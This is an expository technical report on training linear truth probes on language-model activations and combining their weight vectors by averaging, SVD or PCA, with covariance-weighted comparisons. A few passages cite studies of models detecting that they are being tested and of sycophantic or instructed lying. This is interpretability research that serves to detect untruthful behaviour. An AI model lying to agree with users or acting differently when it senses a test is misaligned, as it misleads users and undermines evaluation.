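# Extracting a shared truth direction from many language model probes

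## What truth probes are and why researchers combine them

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to estimate whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Researchers have trained such probes on arithmetic, trivia questions, sentences about cities and much else, and each training set yields a different probe. From early on, they have asked whether the probes share a truth direction that would separate true from false across many tasks. One way to look for this direction is to combine the coefficients of many probes, either by averaging them or by using a matrix decomposition to extract the part they share.

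### Activations, layers and weight vectors

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which they label true, and "The city of Baghdad is in China", which is false. A language model splits each sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe this as a stream in which each layer computes a result from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The model predicts the next token from the final sum. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

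Researchers have to choose which of a model's many activations to probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. They used the final token, because information in the model flows only forwards through the text and only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark chose nearly the same position by experiment. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a true statement, and measured how far the model's preference moved from the word "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of activations that shifted this preference was at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation, and they trained their probes there.

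A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation $h$ by a coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The coefficients form the weight vector $w$, which has as many entries as the activation and is therefore a direction in activation space. The probe's score is the total before squeezing. All activations with a score of zero lie on a flat surface at right angles to $w$, which *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) calls the truthfulness hyperplane. A successful probe puts the Sevastopol sentence on the positive side and the Baghdad sentence on the negative side. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true item above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is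 perfect.

### Fitting the weight vector

Most probes in this literature come from one of three recipes. Write $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the average activations of the true and the false items. The simplest recipe, difference in means, takes the arrow from one average to the other:

$$w_{\text{DM}}=\mu^+-\mu^-.$$

Logistic regression searches instead for the $w$ and $b$ that make the labels most probable. With $y_i=+1$ for a true item and $-1$ for a false one, it minimises

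$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

which is the form that Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use. The last term penalises long weight vectors. Without it, a probe with thousands of coefficients and only some hundreds of examples could often separate its training data perfectly in many different ways.

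Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the difference in means and corrects it for the variation inside each class:

$$w_{\text{LDA}}=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after each has lost its own class's mean. The three are not interchangeable, and a case with two dimensions is enough to see why. Suppose that truth moves the average activation from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, while some unrelated property, say the length of the sentence, shifts activations back and forth along the diagonal $(1,1)$ with variance 1, and a little noise of variance 0.1 affects each axis. The difference in means lies exactly on the truth axis. LDA returns a vector along $(1.1,-1)$, about 42 degrees away, because some negative weight on the second axis cancels the effect of length. The LDA probe classifies better, yet its weight vector is a worse picture of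 how truth moves the activations. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives the same direction as LDA when both classes follow normal distributions with equal covariance and data are unlimited. Two datasets could therefore have identical truth axes and still produce different weight vectors, simply because different unrelated properties vary in them.

For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), which probes reasoning states rather than truth, builds its directions from class means instead of probe weights. Marks and Tegmark have some causal evidence for the same preference. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model moved towards treating them as true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is as confident as for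 real truths. For probes trained on the city sentences in LLaMA-2-13B, the difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the advantage may depend a good deal on the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared all three recipes by how well probes carried over between domains, and chose logistic regression. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also includes a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks the widest gap between the classes.

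All of these need labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced, does without them. They take a yes-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No"; exactly one member of this contrast pair is true. After subtracting the mean of all "Yes" activations and the mean of all "No" activations separately, so that the word itself stops mattering, they fit a linear probe whose probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ minimise

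$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes the most prominent difference left after removing the "Yes"/"No" difference is knowledge, when it could be something else.

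### Statement truth and answer correctness

These studies use "truth" for two different labels. The first is statement truth, which applies to a text that the researcher supplies. The Baghdad sentence, for example, is false regardless of how the model processes it. The second is answer correctness, which applies to the model's own output. Azizian and colleagues let a model answer a question, have a language model judge the answer against a reference answer, and use the verdict to label the activation at or just before the end of the answer. Marks and Tegmark exclude this case from their study; in their sense, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Li and colleagues use an intermediate case. They join questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, to the benchmark's own true and false answers, so the text looks like question answering but the model has not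 produced the answer.

The distinction matters because of question difficulty, meaning how often the model answers a question wrongly. A dataset can include as many true as false statements at every level of difficulty. Difficulty alone then carries no information about the label, though hard true and false statements may be harder to separate. Poulis and colleagues study this situation by increasing one cause of difficulty, a statement's complexity, which is the number of facts or arithmetic operations it involves. They find that probes generalise much worse after a few facts or operations are added.

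When a probe is trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct, the label is correlated with difficulty, because the model gets hard questions wrong more often. Suppose half of a dataset's questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, but only 30% of the hard half. A probe that detected only whether a question was easy would reach an AUROC of 0.81 without any information about the particular answer. Linear probes can learn this kind of shortcut. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that they can rank problems by difficulty from activations, and that a probe trained on one language works on others.

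### Two decompositions and three things to decompose

Now take $K$ probes and stack their weight vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factorises it as

$$W=USV^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, and $s_j^2/\sum_i s_i^2$ is the share of the rows' total squared length that lies along direction $j$. The entries of $US$, called loadings, measure how strongly each probe's weight vector points along each direction. The leading component is therefore the line through the origin along which the weight vectors have the largest total squared length.

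Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the mean of the rows. Its leading component is the direction of greatest variance,

$$v_1=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\,v^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(W)\,v,$$

so it describes how the vectors differ around their mean, which is no small matter when the mean is the very thing one is after. Neither method fixes a sign. If $v_1$ is a solution, so is $-v_1$, and someone has to check on labelled examples which end is "true".

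The same algebra works on any stack of vectors, and papers about truth directions apply it to three kinds. In the first, each row is the activation of one text. The leading component then captures whatever varies most among the texts, which may not be truth. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of each sentence instead of the punctuation after it, the top components sometimes grouped sentences by that word, so that sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. *Truth is Universal* (2024) first removes much of this unrelated variation by subtracting the mean of each topic and averaging over differences that don't bear on truth. The first component then accounts for about 60% of the remaining variance among affirmative statements.

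In the second use each row is a difference between paired activations. Burns and colleagues took the "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation for every contrast pair and classified questions by the leading PCA component of these differences. This top-component method reached 70.1%, barely behind CCS. EleutherAI, a research group that later tried to improve on it, worked out why so crude a method can succeed. For two scores $A$ and $B$,

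$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the right-hand side is large when the scores of the two versions vary a lot and move in opposite ways, as the scores of a statement and its negation should. A more recent example is *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which applies SVD to differences between true and false versions of statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

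The rest of this report covers the third use, in which the rows of the matrix are probe weight vectors. Each row represents a classifier rather than a text, so a matrix for ten tasks might have only ten rows. Training on labels has already filtered out variation that didn't help distinguish true from false, and the leading SVD component is the direction the classifiers share most. That direction may represent truth, or anything else that predicts the label in most of the tasks.

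PCA results for one kind of vector do not carry over to another. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) studied six properties of prompts in five models. The first principal component of the mean activation differences explained 68–97% of the variance, which the paper attributes to a common signal that someone had modified the prompt. But the weight vectors of probes for the same six properties were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities no greater than 0.25 in absolute value (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular).

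### Why a single probe may not be enough

Burns and colleagues trained a CCS probe on Amazon product reviews and tested it on their other datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.8%, slightly higher than that of probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They took this as evidence that models may represent truth in a way that does not depend on the task, which gave them a reason to suspect a common direction.

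Marks and Tegmark examined the idea with cleaner material, writing sets of statements that each had a fixed template and topic. The sets covered locations of cities, translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers, with negated or combined versions of some of these. When they plotted the leading PCA components of LLaMA-2 activations, true and false statements separated within each set. Across sets, the axes of separation "align often, but not always". The first component from the city sentences also separated true from false statements in several other sets. But in a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, plain and negated city sentences separated along roughly perpendicular axes. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in that model, but along a common direction in LLaMA-2-70B.

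Their explanation is that a dataset can contain a second feature that correlates with truth. Closely associated pairs such as "Paris" and "France" make plain city sentences true but negated ones false. A probe trained on plain sentences can therefore rely on association as much as on truth, and this would go unnoticed until the probe was tested on negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues observed what looks like this failure. In layers 4 to 10, their probe for plain city sentences was nearly perfect on those sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that it ranked them almost exactly backwards. The problem was gone by the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark also found that training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets, as one would expect if the misleading feature cancels out. Their statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so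 even a probe that passes these tests could be tracking what people commonly believe.

Ying and colleagues put the point generally: a probe from one domain may capture a mixture of general and domain-specific directions. In symbols, the weight vector for task $k$ would be

$$w_k=a\,t+r_k,$$

with $t$ the shared truth direction, $a$ the strength with which it appears, and $r_k$ a remainder peculiar to the dataset. Combining probes is an attempt to keep $t$ and lose the remainders. Whether there is a common $t$ to keep is in dispute, and the low cosines between tasks (mostly below 0.5 in Azizian and colleagues' seven datasets, never above 0.31 in the three of *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026)) are the main reason for doubt. But low cosines do not settle it. Let every $w_k$ have length 1, let $t$ have length 1 and $a$ be 0.5, and let the remainders be perpendicular to $t$ and to one another.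 Any two probes then have a cosine of only 0.25, while the average of ten has a cosine of 0.88 with $t$. The calculation depends on the remainders being unrelated. If every dataset rewards the same shortcut, as question difficulty can when the labels record answer correctness, averaging preserves the shortcut just as faithfully as it preserves truth.

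## Training the probes and making their weight vectors comparable

Averaging and decomposition can only find what the weight vectors share, which depends largely on how the probes are trained. Probes trained on trivia in a single template share features of the trivia and the template as well as anything they have learned about truth, but probes from different templates and layers may look unrelated even if the model has one truth direction. The sensible design is to vary the tasks, hold most other things fixed, and convert the vectors to common units before comparing them.

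### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The broadest comparison of these choices used Llama-2-13b-chat, a chat model with 40 layers. It crossed 8 fitting algorithms with 18 datasets and 10 layers, giving about 1,500 probes. Each probe was trained on last-token activations from 400 questions, then classified up to 2,000 questions from every dataset. The topics ranged from product reviews and news to comparisons of numbers. Recovered accuracy is a probe's accuracy on a dataset it wasn't trained on, as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by training directly on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%, while probes from layer 9 or earlier did poorly.

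This measure is lenient on hard datasets. If direct training gives 70% accuracy on yes-no questions, guessing already recovers 71% of that. Still, the best probe, a difference-in-means probe from layer 21 trained on topic labels for encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average, which would be hard to explain if the tasks had nothing in common. LDA did better than difference in means on its own training dataset and worse on others. A check on TruthfulQA ruled out, for 94.6% of the probes above the 80% mark, that they transfer solely because they measure how likely a text is.

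The choice of tasks determines how much each kind of question influences the shared direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes for 25 reasoning tasks in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each model, a probe trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings. But in LLaMA, probes transferred better between tasks of the same type, such as two logic puzzles (average AUROC 0.71), than between tasks of different types (0.65). The 25 tasks include a deduction puzzle and an object-tracking puzzle, each in three sizes. Six rows from these two puzzles would pull the leading SVD component towards whatever the puzzles share, so it makes sense to average each puzzle's three rows into one first.

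In that experiment, Mehrafarin and Konstas copied single activations from a model's written-out reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately, and labelled each activation by whether the resulting answer was correct. These labels differ from both statement truth and ordinary answer correctness. Early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels reached an AUROC of only 0.55 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the real labels. They also kept all activations from one question together in either the training or the test set, because activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other.

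It is safer to build each matrix from probes trained on one kind of label. A direction common to statement-truth and answer-correctness probes would be interesting, but if the matrix mixes both from the start, it is hard to tell which group produced a component. Some labels are also debatable. For example, TruthfulQA includes the question "Are you conscious?", and scoring it requires labeling some answer correct.

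All the probes should be trained on activations from the same layer, since the 17th entry of an activation may not play the same role at layer 10 as at layer 30. Ying and colleagues tested every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 33, where probes transferred best between domains on average. The best layer varies with the task, so a common layer is a compromise. They chose the layer using some of the same datasets on which they later reported transfer, so their results may be slightly inflated.

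The evidence on token position is mixed. Ying and colleagues got the best transfer by averaging the activations of all tokens in the model's response. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. They found the last token more stable than averaging, which seemed to dilute the signal in the longer Reddit posts. Using the last token can also cause problems if the text continues after the answer. When a distracting suffix followed the answer, CCS on the 28-layer model GPT-J worked much better at intermediate layers than at the final one, where the activation mainly serves to predict the next token.

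Yao and colleagues also compared fitting methods on identical activations. Logistic regression and a support vector machine gave nearly the same direction (cosine close to 1). The difference in means had a cosine with either of them that was mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter data and about 0.5 on Reddit. In a matrix that mixes these methods, differences between methods will therefore look like differences between tasks. The penalty $\lambda$ can also matter. Ying and colleagues report that chat training moves probes for sycophantic lying (agreeing with a user against the model's own earlier answer) away from other truth probes, but in their Qwen models this appeared with a penalty of 1 and not with 0.0001.

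### How much the prompt contributes

The most detailed measurement of the prompt's effect concerns evaluation awareness, which is whether a model detects that it is being tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that present ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Every pair surrounded the same task texts. The direction for a pair was the difference between the mean activations under its two prompts.

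Across ten models, two directions from the same prompt pair but separate halves of the texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs. The wording of the test announcement accounted for another 39.9%, and the wording of the ordinary-use prompt for 31.5%. The results were similar when using the last token instead of the average of all tokens, with a cosine of 0.35 between pairs.

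Adding more texts does not solve this problem, because a single text already recovered a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99. This stability depends on how the prompts are constructed. In another group's prompts, where the wording varied from item to item, one item gave a cosine of just 0.14 with the full direction. The choice of pair could even reverse a conclusion. When Noël correlated the probes' scores with model size in four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair. Details that published descriptions often leave out also had a large effect, including which layers to include, whether to drop the token that marks the start of a text, and which newline convention to use. Across 12 combinations, these details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other factor.

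This design probably overstates the problem for truth probes. In Noël's experiment the two prompts are the two classes, so their wording directly affects the difference in means. A truth probe usually has the same prompt around true and false statements, so whatever the prompt adds equally to both cancels out. But a prompt can also change how the model processes the statement, and that effect does not cancel. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes for the same tasks with and without instructions to the model. The resulting directions had low cosine similarity in early and middle layers, and for factual tasks they were almost perpendicular. Arithmetic probes trained without an instruction generalized better than factual ones to activations from prompts with an instruction to judge correctness.

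The comparison on Llama-2-13b-chat may show the same effect. Its 18 datasets formed three clusters based on how well probes transferred between them, and the clusters matched the three papers the datasets came from. Each paper used its own format, and one ended every item with "The probability of the answer being plausible is". The papers also differed in subject matter, so format may not fully explain the clusters. Still, low cosines between tasks with different templates are only weak evidence that the tasks themselves have different truth directions.

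Using one template for every task removes this source of disagreement, but it also makes the template's effect common to all the probes, so a decomposition could include it in the shared direction. A better design gives each task several templates and averages over them before comparing tasks. The number of templates needed is uncertain. Noël estimates about nine prompt pairs, but that estimate is for ranking models by their scores, and it assumes that the models differ as much as published results imply.

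### Why equally accurate probes can have different weights

Even with the task, prompt and layer fixed, the labels may not determine a unique weight vector. Suppose that every true statement has the activation $(1,1,\dots,1)$ and every false one $(-1,-1,\dots,-1)$. Any single entry then separates the two classes perfectly. A probe that uses only the first entry and a probe that uses only the second make identical predictions, yet their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. The difference in means lies along $(1,1,\dots,1)$, and removing that direction from the activations leaves no difference between the classes for a linear probe to use.

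Repeated runs of CCS, the method that trains on yes-no pairs without labels, find something close to this in real models. Over 20 runs, each required to return a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, average accuracy declined only slightly, with an especially small decline in UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering. After the first CCS direction was removed from UnifiedQA's activations, the next probe still reached 91% accuracy, compared with 92% before. Removing the difference in means instead lowered accuracy to about 50%, both for CCS and for probes trained with labels.

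So CCS had found one of many directions that carry the information, and none of these had to be the direction along which the two classes lie apart. Even random, untrained weight vectors classified well in this test, partly because the scoring allows all predictions to be swapped when accuracy falls below 50%. The accuracy of random vectors is therefore a fairer baseline than 50% for judging whether a method has singled out a good direction.

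Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the gap between the two kinds of direction in 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. For each probe they computed an activation pattern,

$$a=\Sigma w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of $a$ measures how much one entry of the activation rises and falls with the probe's score. The patterns were nearly identical to the differences between class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weight vectors were far from their own patterns: the median cosine was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

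Weight vectors also changed more with the training data than patterns did. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the least similar pair. The median cosine for that pair was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for weights, and 0.99 for patterns. This makes sense if the labels barely constrain some weights. A weight has almost no effect on the score along a direction in which activations hardly vary, so noise and the penalty determine its value.

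Two probes with a low cosine can also rank texts differently. When Yao and colleagues applied Twitter probes to Reddit and Reddit probes to Twitter, they obtained AUROCs of about 0.7–0.8, although the directions had cosines of only 0.2–0.4. Interchangeable probes, like the first-entry and second-entry probes in the example, would have ranked the same questions in the same order. But for probes fitted by logistic regression or a support vector machine, the rank correlation often fell to 0.5 or less in deeper layers. The top fifths of the two rankings often had less than 20% of their questions in common. The Reddit direction gave high scores to long arguments structured around rhetorical questions, whereas the Twitter direction gave them to short quips. Comparing two probes' scores on the same texts can reveal such a difference, which their AUROCs and ordinary cosine cannot.

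### Converting the vectors to common units

Many probes learn from standardised activations. The software subtracts a mean $\mu_j$ from each entry and divides by the entry's standard deviation $\sigma_j$, so that the penalty treats large and small entries alike. The fitted weights then refer to the standardised entries. To apply to the original activations, they need the same division:

$$w_{\text{raw},j}=\frac{w_j}{\sigma_j},\qquad b_{\text{raw}}=b-w_{\text{raw}}\cdot\mu.$$

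Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation can change a vector's direction as well as its length. With standard deviations of 1 and 10, the vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,0.1)$, which rotates it by 39 degrees. If each task has its own standard deviations, comparing the fitted weights directly means comparing vectors in different coordinate systems.

Probes fitted after PCA on the activations need a similar conversion. Let the rows of $P$ be the principal directions that the researcher kept, and $m$ the mean that PCA subtracted, so that the probe receives $z=P(h-m)$. Yao and colleagues write out the equivalent probe for the full activation:

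$$w_{\text{full}}=P^{\top}w_z,\qquad b_{\text{full}}=b-w_{\text{full}}\cdot m.$$

The converted probe gives exactly the same scores as the original. If standardisation came before PCA, one maps the weights back with $P^{\top}$ and then divides them by the standard deviations.

The mapping cannot restore directions that PCA discarded. Yao and colleagues kept 64 components, chosen separately for each dataset. Each converted vector has zero weight outside its own 64-dimensional subspace, so two vectors can agree only where their subspaces overlap. This may account for some of the low cosines between Twitter and Reddit. Fitting a single PCA on activations from all tasks avoids this mismatch, but the number of components still needs checking. For rhetorical questions, reducing the space to 64 components changed the AUROC of difference-in-means probes by less than one percentage point. The reduction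 may matter more for truth. When Ying and colleagues plotted their activations along the directions of greatest variance, true and false statements were mixed together, and they concluded that truth lies in directions of lower variance.

Next, every vector has to point towards "true". Probes trained with labels normally do so already, unless someone coded errors as 1. For CCS or PCA on activations, $w$ and $b$ both change sign if, among labelled items from the probe's own task, true ones score lower on average than false ones. Flipping a vector merely because it disagrees with the others would be a mistake. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest, and its AUROC on the other kinds of truth they tested was about 0.28. Flipping it would have made the probes appear to agree more and hidden a real reversal.

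Sign errors do more damage in some methods than in others. SVD depends on the rows only through

$$W^{\top}W=\sum_k w_kw_k^{\top},$$

in which changing $w_k$ to $-w_k$ has no effect. Its leading component is therefore immune to such errors, though the loading of the reversed probe changes sign. An average, or PCA on the weight vectors, can go badly wrong.

The remaining choice is whether to normalize the vectors' lengths. Logistic regression tends to return long vectors when the classes are easy to separate and short ones under a strong penalty. Mehrafarin and Konstas selected the penalty separately for each probe, from a range of 0.0001 to 1,000. This is a good way to get accurate probes, but differences in length between tasks then mean little. SVD weights each vector by its squared length, so one vector three times as long as each of nine others contributes half of the total weight. Dividing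 every vector by its length gives them all equal weight.

Dividing each vector by its length also gives a failed probe as much influence as a good one. Qwen's probe for one causal-judgement task reached an AUROC of only 0.52, and it is better to leave out a vector like that than to scale it up. For differences in means, keeping the original lengths can make sense, because each length is the distance between the average true and average false activations, and a researcher may want tasks with a larger distance to count for more.

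### The covariance-weighted cosine

With all vectors in the same coordinates, the ordinary cosine still gives equal importance to directions in which activations vary a lot and directions in which they barely vary. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a covariance-weighted version, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma w_B}}.$$

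The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the same activations, and the square roots are the standard deviations of those scores, so the expression is the correlation between the scores. In the example with $(1,1,\dots,1)$, it equals 1 for the first-entry and second-entry probes, as it should for classifiers that always agree. It doesn't depend on the coordinate system, provided that the weights and the covariance matrix use the same one.

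Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset, tested them on another, and compared the resulting AUROC with the cosine similarity between each probe and one trained on the test dataset. In linear fits, covariance-weighted cosine similarity predicted AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The activations had 8,192 entries, but their variance was concentrated in fewer than about 100 effective dimensions. Most ordinary cosines were near zero, whether the probe transferred almost perfectly (AUROC of 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts) or poorly (0.60 from sycophancy to definitions). In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, $R^2$ was at least 0.957 for the covariance-weighted cosine and ranged from 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary one.

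Part of this success follows from the algebra. Suppose that the target's own probe is an LDA probe. Up to scale, $w_B=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the target's class means. (Whether $\Sigma$ includes the difference between the classes affects only the length of $w_B$.) Then

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A\cdot\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_A}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu}}.$$

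The first factor is the gap between the transferred probe's average scores for true and false items, in units of the standard deviation of its scores. The second factor is the same for every transferred probe. The cosine therefore measures how well probe $A$ separates the target's classes, relative to the best any linear probe could do, so it should be closely related to AUROC. The $R^2$ of 0.98 is good evidence that ordinary cosines are misleading, but the formula can't predict transfer to an unlabeled task, because it requires a probe trained on that task.

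In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, length shifted activations along $(1,1)$ and the LDA weights were $(1.1,-1)$. If a second task has the same truth axis but length shifts its activations along $(1,-1)$, its LDA weights are $(1.1,1)$. The ordinary cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.10, which makes the probes look almost unrelated. But their covariance-weighted cosine on the second task's activations is 0.50, and the first probe has an AUROC of 0.77 on that task if the activations are normally distributed.

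For a decomposition, the weighting can go into the vectors themselves. Let $\Sigma^{1/2}$ be the symmetric matrix that gives $\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself, and replace each weight vector by $\tilde w=\Sigma^{1/2}w$. Then

$$\tilde w_A\cdot\tilde w_B=w_A^{\top}\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma^{1/2}w_B=w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_B,\qquad \lVert\tilde w\rVert^2=w^{\top}\Sigma w,$$

and so the ordinary cosine between $\tilde w_A$ and $\tilde w_B$ is exactly the covariance-weighted cosine between $w_A$ and $w_B$. Averaging, SVD and PCA can all run on the new vectors. Setting their lengths to 1 means that every probe's scores have the same standard deviation.

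This works only if all the vectors share one $\Sigma$. Ying and colleagues used the covariance of whichever dataset they were testing on, so their similarity between two probes can change with the test data, and no single set of transformed vectors reproduces the whole table. A matrix of many probes needs a pooled covariance, for example

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Sigma_k,$$

with $\Sigma_k$ the covariance of task $k$'s activations around that task's own mean. Subtracting the means task by task keeps differences between topics from dominating $\Sigma$, and the equal weights stop a large dataset from doing so. Pooling is a compromise. In the two-dimensional example it lowers the similarity from 0.50 to 0.40, and nobody should assume that the $R^2$ of 0.98 carries over to it.

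To serve as a probe, an SVD component must be converted back to the original coordinates. Each component is a weighted sum of the rows $\tilde w_k$, so the same weighted sum of the original vectors $w_k$ gives the probe's weight vector. This avoids inverting $\Sigma^{1/2}$, which would magnify noise in directions with very little variance.

Covariance-weighted cosines also need a stricter baseline. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have an ordinary cosine of about ±0.016. If only 100 dimensions carry most of the variance, the covariance-weighted cosine is typically about ±0.1, so a value of 0.15 would mean very little. One suitable check is to compare weight vectors from unrelated tasks, which shows what cosines arise without any real connection. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), which looks for unwanted shortcuts in medical imaging models, did this for fetal ultrasound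 and found that the values clustered narrowly around zero.

That work uses a cruder weighting. It projects the weight vectors onto the principal components that explain 99% of the variance in the activations, keeping at least 50, and then takes ordinary cosines, so all retained components count equally and the rest are ignored. The measure still detected a planted shortcut. When most training images of each body part came from a single scanner, the weights for body part and scanner became more aligned.

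### Weights for reading, patterns for intervening

A weight vector and its activation pattern have different uses. The score $w\cdot h+b$ needs the weights, including those that only cancel an unrelated property. Replacing $w$ with $\Sigma w$ in this formula would usually make a worse classifier. The pattern describes how activations differ when the score differs. More precisely, the best linear prediction of an activation from its score $s$ is

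$$\hat h=\bar h+\frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}\,(s-\bar s),$$

where bars denote averages. As the score rises, the expected activation moves along $\Sigma w$ rather than along $w$. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the LDA weights $(1.1,-1)$ by the first task's covariance gives a vector along $(1,0)$, the axis of truth. The second task's weights and covariance give the same axis, even though the two weight vectors are almost perpendicular.

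For an intervention, which adds a direction to the activations or removes one, the pattern or the difference in means is usually a better first choice than $w$. Adding $w$ also raises the score, but it may push the activation in directions along which the model's own activations rarely vary. Marks and Tegmark's intervention on false statements supports this choice in LLaMA-2-13B, but provides little support in the 70B model. The CCS experiment supports it for removal, since removing the probe's direction barely harmed later probes, while removing the difference in means stopped them from working.

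Patterns have a different weakness, because they include everything that varies with the score. If the true statements in a dataset happen to be shorter, the pattern contains length as well as truth. It includes length in full even if the weight vector discounts it.

A pattern should be computed with the covariance of the activations from the probe's own task, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did. In the two-dimensional example, combining the first task's weights with the pooled covariance gives a vector about 25 degrees away from the truth axis. To find a shared direction for interventions, one can therefore compute each task's pattern separately and then decompose the patterns. Because the patterns nearly equal the differences between class means, the result will be close to what one would get by decomposing those differences directly.

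## Extracting the common direction by averaging, SVD or PCA

Suppose we have $K$ weight vectors from the same layer, in the same units, each with length 1 and pointing towards "true". Stacking them as rows gives a matrix $W$ with $K$ rows and one column per activation entry. Averaging, SVD and PCA each extract a single direction from $W$, and the results can differ greatly.

### The three algorithms

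The mean adds up the rows and divides by their number:

$$\bar w=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k.$$

The average of the probe vectors $w_k$, rescaled to length 1, is the unit vector $v$ with the largest total $\sum_k w_k\cdot v$. A probe that points the other way lowers this total.

SVD without centring looks for the direction with the largest total of squares, $\sum_k (w_k\cdot v)^2$, so a probe counts the same whether it points along $v$ or against it. There are usually far fewer probes than activation entries, so it is easiest to start from the $K\times K$ table of dot products $G=WW^{\top}$. For vectors of length 1 this is just the table of cosines. Let $u$ be the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, meaning that multiplying $u$ by $G$ only stretches it by the factor $\lambda_1$. The leading component and its share of the total squared length are then

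$$v_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_kw_k,\qquad \text{share}=\frac{\lambda_1}{K}.$$

The sign of $v_1$ is still arbitrary. EleutherAI had the same problem with PCA on activation differences and chose the orientation with the higher accuracy on the training set.

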